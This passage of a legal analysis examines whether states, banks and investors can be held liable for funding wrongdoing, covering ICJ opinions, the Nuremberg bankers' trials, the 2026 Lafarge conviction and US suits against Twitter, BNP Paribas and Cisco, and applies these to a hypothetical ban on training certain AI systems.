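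Norway's parliament then suspended new ethical exclusions in November 2025 while a commission reviewed the guidelines. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. Since the government hesitated to sell those shares over the companies' services to Israel, it would probably also hesitate to sell them over an AI treaty.

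Opponents of investors can cite the opinion as evidence that the ICJ thinks investment can assist a wrong. This supports a broad reading of "assist" in disarmament treaties, though the court did not discuss buying shares from other investors. The duty itself binds all states because the court found violations of obligations that every state owes to all others, including respect for the right of peoples to self-determination and the ban on acquiring territory by force. No obligation of that rank forbids training an AI system, so the duty cannot simply be extended to AI.

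### When a sovereign wealth fund acts for its state

The direct application of these duties to a sovereign wealth fund depends on whether its investment counts as an act of the state. International law generally treats a company as separate from its owner, even if the owner is a state.

The clearest case is a fund that is part of the government. Under Article 4, everything an organ of the state does in its official capacity is an act of the state. According to the International Law Commission, this includes commercial acts. Norway's fund has no legal personality, and the central bank manages it for the finance ministry, so the fund's share purchases are acts of Norway. The rule also covers regional governments, so the United Arab Emirates would be responsible for an investment made by a department of the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

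A separate company may still act for the state under Article 5 if the law gives it governmental powers and it is using them. The commentary's example is a railway company with its own police. The state is responsible for the policing but not for the sale of tickets or the purchase of trains. Buying shares in OpenAI is much more like buying trains than policing, so the state would probably not be responsible for it under Article 5.

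That leaves Article 8, which applies if a company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state must control the particular conduct, and owning all the company's shares does not prove that it did. In one case the International Law Commission cites, a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nothing showed that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state when the state used its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result.

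Temasek is owned by Singapore's finance minister, but the government says it does not direct the company's investment decisions. If that is true, Temasek's purchase of OpenAI shares is probably not an act of Singapore. The chairman of Abu Dhabi's MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. His two roles make it easier to suspect that the government directs MGX's investments, but a claimant would still need evidence that it directed the particular investment, such as a cabinet instruction to buy into a developer to secure access to its models.

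Whether a fund's share purchase is attributable to the state matters mainly under an assistance clause, since Article 16 does not cover money for a private American company. A member state would breach such a clause if its fund's purchase was the state's own act and counted as assistance. If the purchase was not the state's act, a claimant would have to show that the government had failed in some duty to regulate the fund.

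### Subsidies and the duty of care

A government may also break international law by subsidising an activity that no treaty bans. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held unanimously that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. It said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, including by subsidising fossil fuels. The court added that the wrongful act is the breach of the duty to protect the climate, not the emissions themselves.

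Here the state is responsible for its own carelessness, not as an accessory, so nobody has to identify a principal act. The idea predates climate law. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, even though another state had laid them, as the International Law Commission notes.

Suppose a government gives cheap land, electricity and public money to an AI developer on its territory. Experts warn that the developer's next system could help people attack hospitals or power grids abroad, but the government neither requires tests nor sets conditions on the money. If serious harm follows, an injured state could argue that the government paid for a foreseeable danger and did nothing to control it. The climate opinion helps this claimant because the court judged risk by the severity of the possible harm as well as its probability, and did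 not accept scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay precautions.

But the court was applying a duty to protect the environment, and states have not agreed that an equally demanding duty covers harm done by software. The court could also measure governments' conduct against climate treaties and decades of scientific assessments that those governments had approved. AI has no comparable body of agreed findings, so it would be much harder to establish what a careful government should have done. Because the duty is one of effort, a state that subsidised a developer and also enforced reasonable safety tests would probably have met it even if an accident followed. A claimant would also have to show that the government's failure caused its injury, which may be difficult when a stranger in a third country misused the system.

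The reasoning is therefore most persuasive against a government that both hosts and subsidises reckless development. It is weak against a foreign state that only owns shares in the developer, because that state usually has no power to regulate the work. The reasoning places no duty on private investors. However, if a government subsidises gas-fired power for data centres without regard to its climate obligations, the 2025 opinion applies directly to the subsidy, no matter how safe the models are.

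## Criminal trials of financiers, from Nuremberg to Lafarge

Criminal law binds private bankers and company directors, even though the rules of state responsibility do not. The earliest major judgments on financiers came from American military tribunals at Nuremberg, which tried German officials and businessmen after the main trial of the Nazi leaders. The law they applied covered anyone who was an accessory to a crime against humanity or took "a consenting part" in one, so a financier could be guilty without having harmed anyone himself.

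### Two bankers in the Ministries case

Most of the defendants in the Ministries case, decided in April 1949, were senior government officials, but two were bankers. Karl Rasche sat on the management board of Dresdner Bank, a large commercial bank. Emil Puhl was vice-president of the Reichsbank, the central bank, and ran it from day to day.

Dresdner Bank had lent very large sums to businesses run by the SS, the Nazi organisation that operated the concentration camps. These businesses used camp prisoners as forced labour. The tribunal found it inconceivable that Rasche had not known what the loans were for, because experienced bankers do not approve lending on that scale without asking, but it still acquitted him. It compared the bank to a merchant who sells building materials knowing that the finished house will be used unlawfully. The judges reasoned that a bank sells credit in the same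 way, and that charging interest does not make it a partner in the borrower's business. They said such a loan might be immoral, but they were not prepared to call it a violation of international law.

A separate charge of taking part in the slave-labour programme also concerned loans to SS enterprises. The tribunal acquitted Rasche of it mainly because the evidence did not show that he helped decide on the loans or knew how the SS was treating its workers. The doubt about his knowledge is hard to reconcile with the finding that he must have known how the borrowers would use the money. The judges added that even a decisive role in the lending would hardly have made him guilty. Rasche's acquittal is still the main authority for the view that lending is not complicity, and lawyers have cited it in American civil suits against banks, but part of it rests on a lack of evidence.

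The tribunal did convict Rasche of plunder and of membership in the SS, and sentenced him to seven years. On the day in March 1939 when German troops entered Prague, a Dresdner director arrived in uniform at a Czech bank, the Böhmische Escompte-Bank. Dresdner had no recorded shares in the bank but soon held about 70% of it, with Rasche as its chairman. Over the next two years the Prague bank arranged forced sales of Jewish property for about 232 million koruna and earned 4.9 million in commission. Rasche also negotiated for a steelworks with a member of the Rothschild family whom the Gestapo was holding prisoner, and Rasche hinted at drastic measures if the man refused.

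Puhl's case concerned valuables that the SS had stolen from camp prisoners, many of whom it had murdered. From August 1942 the SS brought the Reichsbank 76 deliveries of banknotes, jewellery, watches and, from that November, gold teeth. The bank credited the proceeds to an account under the false name Max Heiliger, for the benefit of the state. Puhl arranged the handling and told his staff to keep it secret.

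Puhl argued that the law obliged the central bank to accept gold and foreign currency. The tribunal replied that disposing of stolen goods is hardly a banking operation. Robbing the victims was one of the aims of the extermination programme, so anyone who knowingly disposed of the loot took part in the programme. The judges found that Puhl had known from the start that the property came from camp inmates, and that he had gone beyond his ordinary duties by ordering secrecy. They considered his part minor and sentenced him to five years.

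Prosecutors also accused Puhl of helping to finance slave labour through a 1939 loan of 8 million Reichsmarks to an SS company set up to exploit prisoners. The tribunal acquitted him on this charge because the bank's president appeared to have made the decision. It convicted both bankers for conduct other than lending.

### Flick's payments to Himmler

Friedrich Flick, who controlled a large coal and steel group, and his former deputy Otto Steinbrinck belonged to a circle of businessmen around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Each contributed about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year to a fund at Himmler's disposal, and both said they had not known what he did with it.

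In December 1947 the Nuernberg Military Tribunal convicted both men. They had given Himmler "a blank check", and the judges had no doubt that some of the money had helped to maintain his criminal organisation. The judges considered it "immaterial whether it was spent on salaries or for lethal gas". On this reasoning, the fact that money is interchangeable counts against the funder. If the organisation as a whole is criminal, a payment towards any of its costs supports the crimes, and the prosecutor does not need to trace it.

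Neither man shared the aims of the SS. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted that Steinbrinck had tried to free an imprisoned pastor and that Flick had sheltered one of the conspirators who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. Flick described his membership of the circle as a kind of insurance. The judges treated the fear of reprisals as a reason for a lighter sentence but not as a defence. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*, Flick received seven years and Steinbrinck five. Flick's sentence also covered slave labour and plunder, and Steinbrinck's covered his membership of the SS, so neither term shows what sentence the payments alone would have brought.

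### Why the tribunals treated loans differently

Rasche belonged to the same circle, and Dresdner Bank paid into the same fund, partly at his insistence. The judges in the Ministries case acquitted him over these payments because no evidence proved that he knew of any unlawful use. The judges in the Flick case had rejected the same claim of ignorance. The two panels disagreed about how much a donor to Himmler must have known, so no single rule explains all the verdicts.

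The defendants' conduct explains more of the verdicts. Flick and Steinbrinck gave money away and got no commercial return, so it is natural to say that they supported the recipient. Puhl disposed of the victims' property, and Rasche helped to take it in Prague. But the loans Rasche's bank made were ordinary banking business, at a normal rate of interest and usually with security. Himmler could also spend the donations on anything, whereas the loans went to businesses that made goods for sale. This difference is less persuasive, since those businesses depended on the prisoners' labour.

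The comparison with a merchant was already doubtful in 1949, because a seller could be an accomplice. Three years earlier a British military court in Hamburg had sentenced Bruno Tesch, the owner of a pest-control firm, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The gas was a standard pesticide and they sold it commercially, but the court was satisfied that they knew the SS was killing people with it. The only possible defence of Rasche's acquittal is that gas was the means of killing, whereas credit can pay for almost anything.

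If a future statute made it a crime to train a certain kind of AI system, a bank that had lent money for the developer's data centre would cite Rasche in its defence. A cloud company that knowingly supplied the computing power for the prohibited training would be closer to Tesch, even if it charged its usual prices.

### Must the helper want the crime?

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a knowledge standard for accomplices in the *Furundžija* case of 1998, after reviewing the postwar judgments, including the Zyklon B case. Under this standard, accomplices must know that their help assists the crime, and the help must have a substantial effect on it.

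In February 2013 the tribunal's appeals judges added a condition that help must be "specifically directed" towards the crimes, which would have protected many funders. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, had sent weapons and officers to Bosnian Serb forces that committed atrocities. The judges acquitted him because they were not satisfied that his help met this condition. The Bosnian Serb army was also fighting an ordinary war, and the supplies could have been meant for that. An investor could make much the same argument about shares in a company with both lawful and unlawful business.

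The Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected this condition seven months later. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, had supplied arms to Sierra Leonean rebels notorious for murder and mutilation, and received diamonds from them. The court held that knowledge was enough and upheld his 50-year sentence. In January 2014, the Yugoslavia tribunal also abandoned the condition in another case.

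The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is more favourable to funders. Under Article 25(3)(c), accomplices must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". On the usual reading, knowing that the help will facilitate the crime is not enough. Some lawyers read the provision more loosely because under Article 30, which covers intent in general, people intend a consequence if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

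Suppose an investor puts $50 million into a company that runs private prisons for a military government. She knows that the guards torture political prisoners and will do so in the new wing her money pays for. She finds this distasteful, but expects a 12% return. She can be guilty under the knowledge standard if her money has a substantial effect on the crime, but she probably isn't guilty under the purpose standard, because the company would pay her the same if the torture stopped.

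The outcome is less clear if the profit comes from the crime itself. Suppose the company makes its money by forcing the prisoners to work unpaid in a mine. The investor still wants only a return, but she expects it to come from the forced labour, so a prosecutor could argue that she wants the labour as a means to the profit. The argument that an investor only wanted to make money is therefore strongest when the return does not depend on the crime.

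If training some kind of AI were a crime, a venture fund that backed a specialist developer would struggle to make this plea, because its shares in the developer would gain most of their value from the prohibited system. A bank that earned fixed interest on a data centre loan, or a pension fund that held the developer as one of hundreds of companies in an index, could make it more convincingly.

Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. It is enough that they know the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, for his part in an attack on a village. A funder who knew that a militia was planning a massacre could be guilty under it without wanting anyone to die. But the ICC tries only genocide,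 crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so AI development as such is outside its jurisdiction. The knowledge standard is relevant here mainly because national courts and legislators could copy it.

### A treaty that makes the funding itself a crime

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1999, avoids much of this argument. Article 2 makes it an offence to provide or collect funds unlawfully and wilfully, "directly or indirectly", for certain violent acts. These include hijackings, hostage-takings and bombings that other treaties already prohibit, as well as any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or pressure a government.

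The funder must intend the money to be used for such an act or know that it is to be used for one, "in full or in part". Knowledge is also enough under New Zealand's cluster munitions law, which uses nearly the same words.

Under Article 2(3), financing can be an offence even if the money is never used for an attack. Suppose a man sends €10,000 to a group that he knows will spend it on a bombing, and the police freeze the transfer the next morning. If no bombing takes place, there may be no crime for him to be an accomplice to under the ordinary rules of complicity, but he has already committed the offence under the convention. Article 2 also covers attempts and accomplices to the financing, who could include a banker who knowingly passes the money on.

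The convention still requires a connection with violence. A donor who reasonably believes that a group will spend the money on a clinic does not know that it will pay for an attack, even if the donation frees other money for weapons. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has since required governments to close this gap by making it a crime to knowingly finance a terrorist organisation for any purpose. This is close to the Flick tribunal's view that it does not matter what such an organisation spends the money on.

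### What counts as "funds" in Ukraine v. Russia

Article 1 of the convention defines funds as "assets of every kind" and lists examples such as bank credits, shares and bonds. Ukraine relied on the broad opening words when it sued Russia before the ICJ in 2017, alleging that Russia had failed to stop people, including Russian officials, from supplying armed groups in eastern Ukraine with weapons and training as well as money. Ukraine said one of the weapons was the missile system that shot down a Malaysian airliner in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

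The court rejected this reading in its judgment of 31 January 2024. It held that funds are resources provided for their monetary or financial value, not the means of committing an attack, such as weapons and training camps. All the examples in Article 1 are financial, and the convention concerns the flow of money to terrorists. The definition extends beyond cash to include, for example, a gold bar that a group will sell, but it excludes a rifle that the group will fire.

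This removed most of Ukraine's case. The court found that Russia had breached the financing convention only by failing to investigate people Ukraine had named as suspected funders, and it awarded no compensation. The judgment does help prosecutors prove knowledge, because the court accepted that a funder's knowledge can be inferred from the circumstances, such as the recipient being notorious for terrorist acts.

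An AI statute that borrowed this definition would treat the venture fund's cash, a loan or a bond as funds. But a court might class computing power that a cloud company supplied for a prohibited training run with the rifle, because it is valuable for what it does. The statute would then cover distant investors but not the company that provided the machines, unless the drafters listed computing power separately or relied on the ordinary law of complicity to cover it.

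### Lafarge's payments in Syria

In 2026, a French court applied a financing ban of this kind to a large company, the cement manufacturer Lafarge. Lafarge had bought an unfinished plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2007 and opened it in 2010. After civil war broke out, it evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 and left Syrian employees to run the plant. In 2013 and 2014, it paid three armed groups, Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham, so that production could continue. The Paris criminal court put the total at €5,593,897, according to the law firm Gide's commentary, *Jugement Lafarge* (2026). The payments were for security, tolls, raw materials and intermediaries' fees.

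Former employees and two campaign groups filed the original complaint against Lafarge in 2016. On 13 April 2026 the court convicted the company of financing terrorism and breaching international sanctions. It also convicted eight individuals, according to *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria* (Bradic, 2026). Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison and a fine of €225,000. His deputy Christian Herrault received five years and the same fine, and both went to jail immediately. Of two former heads of the Syrian subsidiary, Bruno Pescheux received five years and Frédéric Jolibois received three years, two of them suspended (*Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge*, 2026).

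The defendants said that the armed groups had extorted the money. The judges answered that Lafarge could have closed the plant when the demands began, but had stayed for commercial reasons. The company also received benefits in return, including passes for its lorries and protection from Turkish competitors. Flick had also paid partly out of fear, but he lived under the regime he was paying, whereas Lafarge's directors were in Paris and could have withdrawn the company from Syria at any time.

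The court's treatment of motive is the most important part for other funders. According to Gide's summary, knowingly paying a terrorist organisation is enough for the offence, even if no attack takes place, the payer does not want the money to fund one, and the recipient is not on an international list of terrorist groups. The judges found that the defendants must have known what these groups were, given the company's internal documents and the press coverage of the atrocities. They also treated the use of intermediaries and disguised payments as evidence of intent.

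French law, like the convention, refers to knowing what the money is for, but the court inferred this from knowledge of who received it. The law firm Gide is right to question that inference, but it exaggerates in saying that the mental element of the crime is reduced to nothing, since an executive who honestly did not know who was receiving the money would still have a defence. The inference is easy to accept for Islamic State, but it would be much weaker for a recipient with a large lawful business, such as Google.

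The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum for a company. It also imposed a €4.57 million fine for breaching sanctions, which Lafarge must pay jointly with four of the executives. Together, the fines come to about €5.7 million, slightly more than the armed groups received. Lafarge agreed to pay far more in the United States, about $778 million, when it pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations. Because the French fines were so small, the prison sentences are the more serious deterrent in France.

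All the defendants appealed on 28 April 2026, according to Gide. A French appeal court hears the facts again as well as the law, so the findings are not final.

About 190 former employees had asked to join the case as civil parties, but the court held that financing terrorism is an offence against the public interest and does not directly harm individuals. A financing ban is easy to prosecute because nobody has to connect the money with an injury, but for the same reason these victims had no claim.

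French judges are still investigating Lafarge for complicity in crimes against humanity, a charge that does require a connection with particular crimes. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, ruled in the case that an accomplice need only know that the crimes are happening or about to happen and that the help makes them easier. It held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with purely criminal aims can be complicity, even if the payer's only interest is business. French law thus applies the knowledge standard even to a company that seeks only profit, whose directors might not be liable under the Rome Statute.

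Lafarge was the payer, however, not an investor in the people it paid. None of the defendants was a bank or outside shareholder that had financed Lafarge. The parent company was convicted over payments made through its 98.7%-owned subsidiary. Gide describes the court as taking a broad view of when a parent is liable for a business it helps manage. A venture fund that owned a few percent of a developer and had no say in its decisions would be much further removed from the offence.

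### The Lundin Oil trial in Sweden

Ian Lundin, the former chairman of the Swedish company Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, its former chief executive, are waiting for a verdict on charges of complicity in war crimes in Sudan. According to ThePrint, prosecutors allege that the company asked the Sudanese government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing that this meant seizing the area by force. The army and allied militias then committed war crimes against civilians there. Both men deny the charges.

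The trial ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026). The Stockholm district court had planned to give judgment on 3 December 2026 but needed more time to write it. Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) gives the new date as 17 February 2027.

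The two men are accused mainly of helping by requesting security, so a conviction would not establish that funding is complicity. It could still affect people who seek only profit, because Swedish law does not require that the men wanted civilians to die, and nobody suggests that they did. A person can have the necessary intent if they realise that a result may well follow and are indifferent to whether it does. That describes an investor who suspects what a company is doing and does not care, and it is easier to prove than certain knowledge.

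The case also threatens shareholders whom nobody has accused. Prosecutors want the former Lundin company, now called Orrön Energy, to forfeit the profits they link to the crimes. Orrön Energy's *Åklagarens yrkande av förverkande av ekonomiska fördelar i Sudanprocessen har ökat* (2023) gives the amount as 2,381,300,000 kronor and disputes both the claim and how it was calculated. If the court orders forfeiture, the company's current shareholders will bear the loss, including any who bought shares long after it left Sudan.

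## US civil suits against Twitter, BNP Paribas and Cisco

The Paris court that convicted Lafarge rejected claims by the company's former employees. In the United States, a jury can award victims millions of dollars from a company that helped the wrongdoer. The rules on which companies victims can sue, and under which law, have changed considerably since 2023. The Supreme Court has rejected two such suits, against Twitter and Cisco, while a New York jury has found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for abuses by Sudan's government.

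### What counts as knowing and substantial assistance

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and Islamic State claimed the attack. The American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, which Congress passed in 2016. The Act allows a claim against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", an act of international terrorism that injures an American. An organisation on the US government's terrorist list must have committed, planned or authorised the attack.

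Congress told the courts to follow a 1983 decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a Washington doctor during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, did not go on the burglaries and knew nothing of the killing, but she kept the accounts and typed the letters for selling the stolen goods. The court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly supported a criminal business for years and violence was a foreseeable result.

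Under *Halberstam*, a claimant must show that the person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act. Courts decide whether the help was substantial by looking at the nature of the act, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, and the defendant's state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer.

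In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (May 2023), the Supreme Court warned judges not to treat these factors as a checklist. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that the defendant must have "consciously and culpably" taken part in the wrongful act to help it succeed. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a defendant who gave little help must have acted more deliberately to be liable.

The relatives alleged that Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that recommendation software had steered users to its videos, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of the group's content. The justices assumed all of this was true and still ruled for the companies. The platforms had treated Islamic State like their billions of other users, and the software matched any kind of content with anyone likely to watch it. At worst the companies had failed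 to stop the group, and a failure to act is rarely aiding and abetting unless the law imposes a duty to act.

The relatives also could not connect the platforms to the Reina attack in particular. The justices did not require a strict link between the help and the attack, but a claimant who can show only a weak link needs evidence of help so pervasive that it supported everything the group did.

The relatives also alleged that Google had approved some Islamic State videos for advertising and shared the revenue with the group. They did not say how much, and Thomas noted that it could have been as little as $50 for a single video. The decision therefore does not protect a company that knowingly passes large sums to terrorists. Thomas also left open the possibility of liability for someone who provides a routine service in an unusual way.

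A bank that lends on standard terms to any creditworthy customer can compare itself with Twitter. A venture fund would find that comparison harder to make, because it chooses a company, negotiates terms and often advises the managers afterwards. That relationship is more like Hamilton's, though the fund would still have to know about the wrongdoing to be liable.

The Court made the test harder to meet in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), after Mexico accused American gunmakers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The justices held unanimously that an accomplice must take part in a crime and want to bring it about, and that indifference to some customers' crimes is not enough. This is close to a purpose standard and would protect most investors who want only a return.

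### The jury verdict against BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas did business with Sudan from Geneva. It provided money transfers, currency exchange, and letters of credit, which guarantee payment for traded goods, according to a brief that the Government of Switzerland (2026) filed in support of the bank. The United States had imposed a nearly total trade embargo on Sudan in 1997. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid over $8.9 billion, a penalty that also covered dealings with Iran and Cuba. The bank admitted playing a critical role in Sudan's economy by financing oil exports, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions and Civil Remedies for Human Rights Abuse*.

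Sudanese refugees living in the United States sued BNP Paribas in 2016. A judge dismissed most of their claims in 2018, partly because American courts do not usually pass judgment on a foreign government's official acts. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, revived the claims a year later. It held that genocide breaks such a fundamental rule that it can never count as an official act.

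Three refugees went to trial in September 2025 as test plaintiffs for a class of more than 20,000. On 17 October the jury awarded them $20.75 million in total for abuses they suffered while BNP Paribas was serving Sudan's government, between 1997 and 2011. The plaintiffs then asked for interest at the Swiss rate of 5% a year, which would bring the total to about $40.5 million.

The jury had to apply Swiss law because almost all of the bank's conduct had taken place in Switzerland. Article 41 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires anyone who unlawfully causes damage, deliberately or carelessly, to pay for it. Under Article 50(1), an instigator, a perpetrator and an accomplice who cause damage together are each liable for the whole of it. Midpage's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas SA* (2025) summarises Judge Alvin Hellerstein's three requirements: Sudan must have committed an illicit act, the bank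 must have consciously assisted it, and the bank's conduct must have been a "natural" and an "adequate" cause of the harm.

The second requirement was easy to meet, despite the word "consciously". Hellerstein told the jurors it was enough that the bank "knew or should have known" that its services were contributing to Sudan's abuses. A careless bank could be held liable under that test, whereas *Taamneh* requires conscious participation. The refugees could not have used the anti-terrorism statute, because Sudan's government was not on the list of terrorist organisations.

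### Did the banking cause the injuries?

Under Swiss law, an act is a natural cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. It is an adequate cause if such an injury was a reasonably foreseeable result. The second condition limits the first, since every event has an endless chain of earlier causes.

In its statement *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas argues that it handled trade in essential goods such as cotton, oil and grain, never weapons, and so did not cause the violence. The obvious reply is that money is interchangeable, and a government that earns more from oil can spend more on soldiers. The Flick tribunal reasoned similarly about payments to Himmler, although a government, unlike the SS, also spends money on schools and roads.

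Under Hellerstein's instructions, the jurors could accept this reply. For natural causation, they had to find only that the abuses would not have happened in the same way, or on the same scale, without the bank's services. For adequate causation, it was enough that banking for Sudan's government would foreseeably make abuses more likely or more intense.

The Swiss government considers both instructions wrong. It cites a boat collision case in which Switzerland's highest court ruled that an act is not a natural cause of damage that would have occurred anyway, even to a lesser extent. It also argues that the jurors should have had to link particular banking services to each refugee's injuries. The same court refused to hold the internet provider Swisscom liable for giving customers access to material that allegedly infringed copyright. That decision resembles *Taamneh* because in both cases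 the company offered the same service to everyone.

Suppose a militia had enough money to burn ten villages, and extra oil money allowed it to burn fifteen. A refugee from one of the fifteen cannot prove that hers was among the additional five. She and every other refugee would lose on the Swiss government's view, and the funder would owe nothing even though its money led to five of the burnings. She could win under Hellerstein's instructions, but so could refugees from the ten villages that the militia would have burned anyway, and the funder could then have to pay for harm it did not cause.

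The bank has a stronger argument about the Swiss evidence. Swiss sanctions at the time included an arms embargo but allowed most ordinary banking with Sudan. The Swiss regulator found no breach of them, though it did find that the bank had exposed itself to excessive legal risk. Hellerstein kept this evidence from the jury, reasoning that permission to do business does not show whether the bank consciously assisted abuses. The jurors did hear about the bank's guilty plea in the United States.

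The judge applied Swiss law because the conduct was Swiss, and the Swiss government says that Article 41 covers only acts that are unlawful in Switzerland. The refugees' expert on Swiss law, Professor Werro, treats Article 50(1) as a separate basis for holding an accomplice liable, even if the accomplice's own conduct was lawful. The Swiss government calls this a minority view. American courts give substantial weight to a foreign government's account of its own law but are not bound by it.

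Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that Hellerstein refused to set the verdict aside in January 2026, finding no "miscarriage of justice". The bank appealed in February. The US government, like the Swiss government, filed a brief supporting the bank in May, while ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, and several other groups filed one supporting the refugees. The latest public step is BNP Paribas' statement of 30 August, *Litige Soudan* (2026), which says that the bank will soon file its reply to the refugees' brief.

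Judge Hellerstein has put thousands of other claims on hold until the appeal is over, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It’s Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026). The bank says he intends to try them individually, so nobody can predict the total from three awards. At the average award of about $6.9 million, 20,000 claims would come to roughly $138 billion.

### Cisco's surveillance system for China

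The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* are members of the spiritual movement Falun Gong and relatives of members. The Chinese Communist Party declared the movement's organisations illegal in 1999. The plaintiffs allege that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, won contracts to develop the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system. They say that Cisco's engineers in the United States built tools that identified individual Falun Gong members from their online activity, and that the company promised in its marketing in China to serve the party's *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against the movement. They also allege that officials used the system to find members, and used stored information about their families to force them to renounce their beliefs.

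No court has tested these allegations. The plaintiffs sued in 2011, and the case never got past the question of whether the law allowed it. If the allegations are true, Cisco was in a much weaker position than Twitter, because a supplier that tailors its product to the persecution of a particular group is hardly indifferent to how the customer uses it. A cloud company that sold standard computing capacity to an AI developer could compare itself with Twitter, but one that designed a cluster for a prohibited training run would look more like Cisco.

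The Supreme Court held on 23 June 2026 that the plaintiffs had no right to sue Cisco, so it did not consider whether Cisco had helped enough. Most of their claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a tort that violates international law. The statute does not list any torts, but in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court said that judges could, with great caution, recognise new ones. The international rule had to be definite and widely accepted, and it had to be prudent to allow the suit without waiting for Congress.

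In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that no new claim under the 1789 statute can ever satisfy the requirement of prudence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that suits over abuses abroad nearly always affect foreign policy, which is the business of the president and Congress, and that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. Since *Sosa*, the Court had also decided that judges must not create such a right if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want it. Barrett found two reasons that apply to every case under the statute: the risk of diplomatic consequences, and the fact that Congress has already passed a narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

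Barrett left in place three claims that the lawmakers of 1789 probably had in mind: piracy, violations of ambassadors' rights and breaches of safe conduct. Foreigners can no longer use the Alien Tort Statute to sue over anything else, even when the defendant personally committed torture. The aiding claim against Cisco therefore failed, because nobody can be liable for aiding a violation when the violation itself gives no right to sue.

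One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the 1991 Act, which makes an individual liable if he "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett read the word as covering people who cause the torture, but not people who assist it indirectly. She relied on *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Court refused to let investors sue a bank for aiding a securities fraud because the statute did not mention aiding and abetting. The 1991 Act does not mention it either, and she considered that omission decisive.

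The vote was six to three on the 1789 statute and eight to one on the torture Act. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined most of Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent but agreed with the majority that the word "subjects" in the torture Act does not cover accomplices. Jackson wrote separately to reject the idea that Congress must use particular words to make accomplices liable.

Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She cited opinions from the 1790s in which Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general said the statute allowed suits over slave raids and the plunder of a British colony, incidents that involved neither ambassadors nor piracy at sea. She saw little diplomatic risk, because Congress and the government had repeatedly condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the suit. A study had counted only 300 cases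 under the statute by 2022, 52 of them successful.

Her historical argument is persuasive, since the majority's main reason for keeping exactly three unwritten claims is that people may have relied on them. She also noted that the torture Act was already 13 years old at the time of *Sosa*, so it was not a new reason to depart from that decision. Barrett answers that the Act has stayed the same while the Court's rule about alternative remedies has become stricter.

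On the torture Act, Sotomayor argued that a company that equips a torture chamber "subjects" the victims to torture in the ordinary sense of the word. Cisco and the US government both accepted that a commander can be liable under the Act for failing to stop his subordinates. She considered that failure a more distant connection to the torture than supplying the tools.

Other victims soon lost their compensation because of the decision. Three Iraqis whom soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib prison had won a $42 million verdict against CACI, a military contractor. CACI (2026) argued in July that *Cisco* had removed the basis for that verdict. The appeals court in Richmond, which had earlier upheld the verdict, struck it down, according to an August announcement that Isenberg (2026) reposted in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*.

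### Claims that remain against a funder

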